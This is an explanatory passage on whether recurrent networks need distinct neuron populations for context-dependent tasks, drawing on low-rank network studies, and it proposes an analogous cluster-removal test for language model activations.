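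The researchers built a new network by fitting a normal distribution to these lists and drawing a fresh list for every neuron. This kept the averages and correlations of the weights but erased any grouping. For comparison, they also drew lists from a fitted mixture of several normal distributions, one for each population. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) had set out the theory for such mixtures, in which each population is a cloud of neurons with its own centre and shape in connectivity space.

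If networks drawn from a single distribution still do the task, it doesn't require separate populations. An earlier poster, Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, lists the minimum for four tasks:

| Task | Feedback loops | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which way a cloud of dots is moving | 1 | 1 |
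| Judge one of two features, depending on a cue | 1 | 2 |
| Compare the sizes of two stimuli across a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Decide whether two stimuli across a delay are the same | 2 | 2 |

Networks needed another feedback loop to remember a stimulus, and another population for two tasks in which the correct response to a stimulus depends on a cue or on an earlier stimulus. On the task with two features, adding feedback loops did not make up for a missing population. Dubreuil and colleagues could not get single-population networks to do this task well, even after retraining the fitted distribution.

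A simplified, one-step version of the cue task shows why. Let A and B be the strengths of the two features. If each population's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the output is approximately

$$y = \sum_p \alpha_p \, g_p \, (a_p A + b_p B)$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the share of neurons in population p, $a_p$ and $b_p$ measure how strongly its output weights correlate with its input weights for A and B, and $g_p$ is its *gain*, the average sensitivity of its neurons to their input. The cue can change only the gain. With one population, the output is always a multiple of $aA + bB$, so the cue can make the network respond more or less strongly, but it can't change the balance between A and B. With two equal populations, one can pass on A and the other B. If the cue sets their gains to 1 and 0, the output is 0.5A, and if it reverses them, the output is 0.5B.

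*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports a similar need on another cue-dependent task, in a network whose random stimulus and output weights stayed fixed during training. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* describes an untrained network of 30,000 neurons in three populations, with weights set directly from the theory so that it selects inputs according to context.

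The groups of neurons a task requires may not be visible in the network's activity. According to Ostojic and Fusi, a feedforward network that starts training with strong output weights learns the cue task almost entirely by changing those weights. Its input weights stay random, so its neurons respond to random mixtures of the two features and their activity shows no groups. The network still depends on groups, but they exist only in the correlations between its input and output weights. A network that starts with weaker output weights learns the same task with neurons that specialise into groups visible in their activity.

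Training doesn't always produce the minimum number of populations. One network that Dubreuil and colleagues trained on the cue task had four populations but used only three. A cluster analysis of its neurons would find all four, and the researchers had to switch populations off to learn what each one did.

### An equivalent test on a language model

To run this test on a language model, researchers would need two altered versions that differ only in whether the groups are present. Redrawing the weights at random is unlikely to work for a whole model. A neuron in a transformer has thousands of weights, and many of them help to store particular facts, which would be lost however the neurons were grouped. The method already has trouble with recurrent networks that are not low-rank. In some of these, the learned weights were correlated with the random weights that training started from. Redrawing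 the learned weights destroyed that correlation and harmed performance, even where groups may not have mattered. So if a model redrawn without groups failed, that would be little evidence that it needed them unless a version redrawn with groups succeeded.

The test would also have to be applied to activations instead of neurons. One version of the model would keep each activation's cluster but take its position within the cluster from another input, as causal scrubbing allows. The other would keep the overall variation of the activations but fill the gaps between clusters. The second version is much harder to make, since later layers may fail only because they never received activations from the gaps during training. Researchers could instead retrain the model with a penalty on uneven spacing. If the retrained model predicted text equally well, the task would not require clusters, but, as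 with codebooks, the result would describe the retrained model and not the original.

The nearest existing comparison is by Shafran and colleagues, who described activations either with many regions or with a single centre. They used these descriptions to choose what to swap, but did not build a model that lacked the regions. A stricter comparison would also give both descriptions the same number of adjustable parameters, so that the one with regions could not perform better merely because it was more flexible.

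The results on recurrent networks suggest starting with tasks that require different responses to the same input in different contexts, because populations mattered in those tasks. A prompt can easily set up such a task, for example by asking for either the colour or the shape of the same red circle. If clusters of activations play a comparable role, filling the gaps between the clusters for the two instructions should make the model mix up the two questions, but it should still be able to answer either one when only that question ever occurs.
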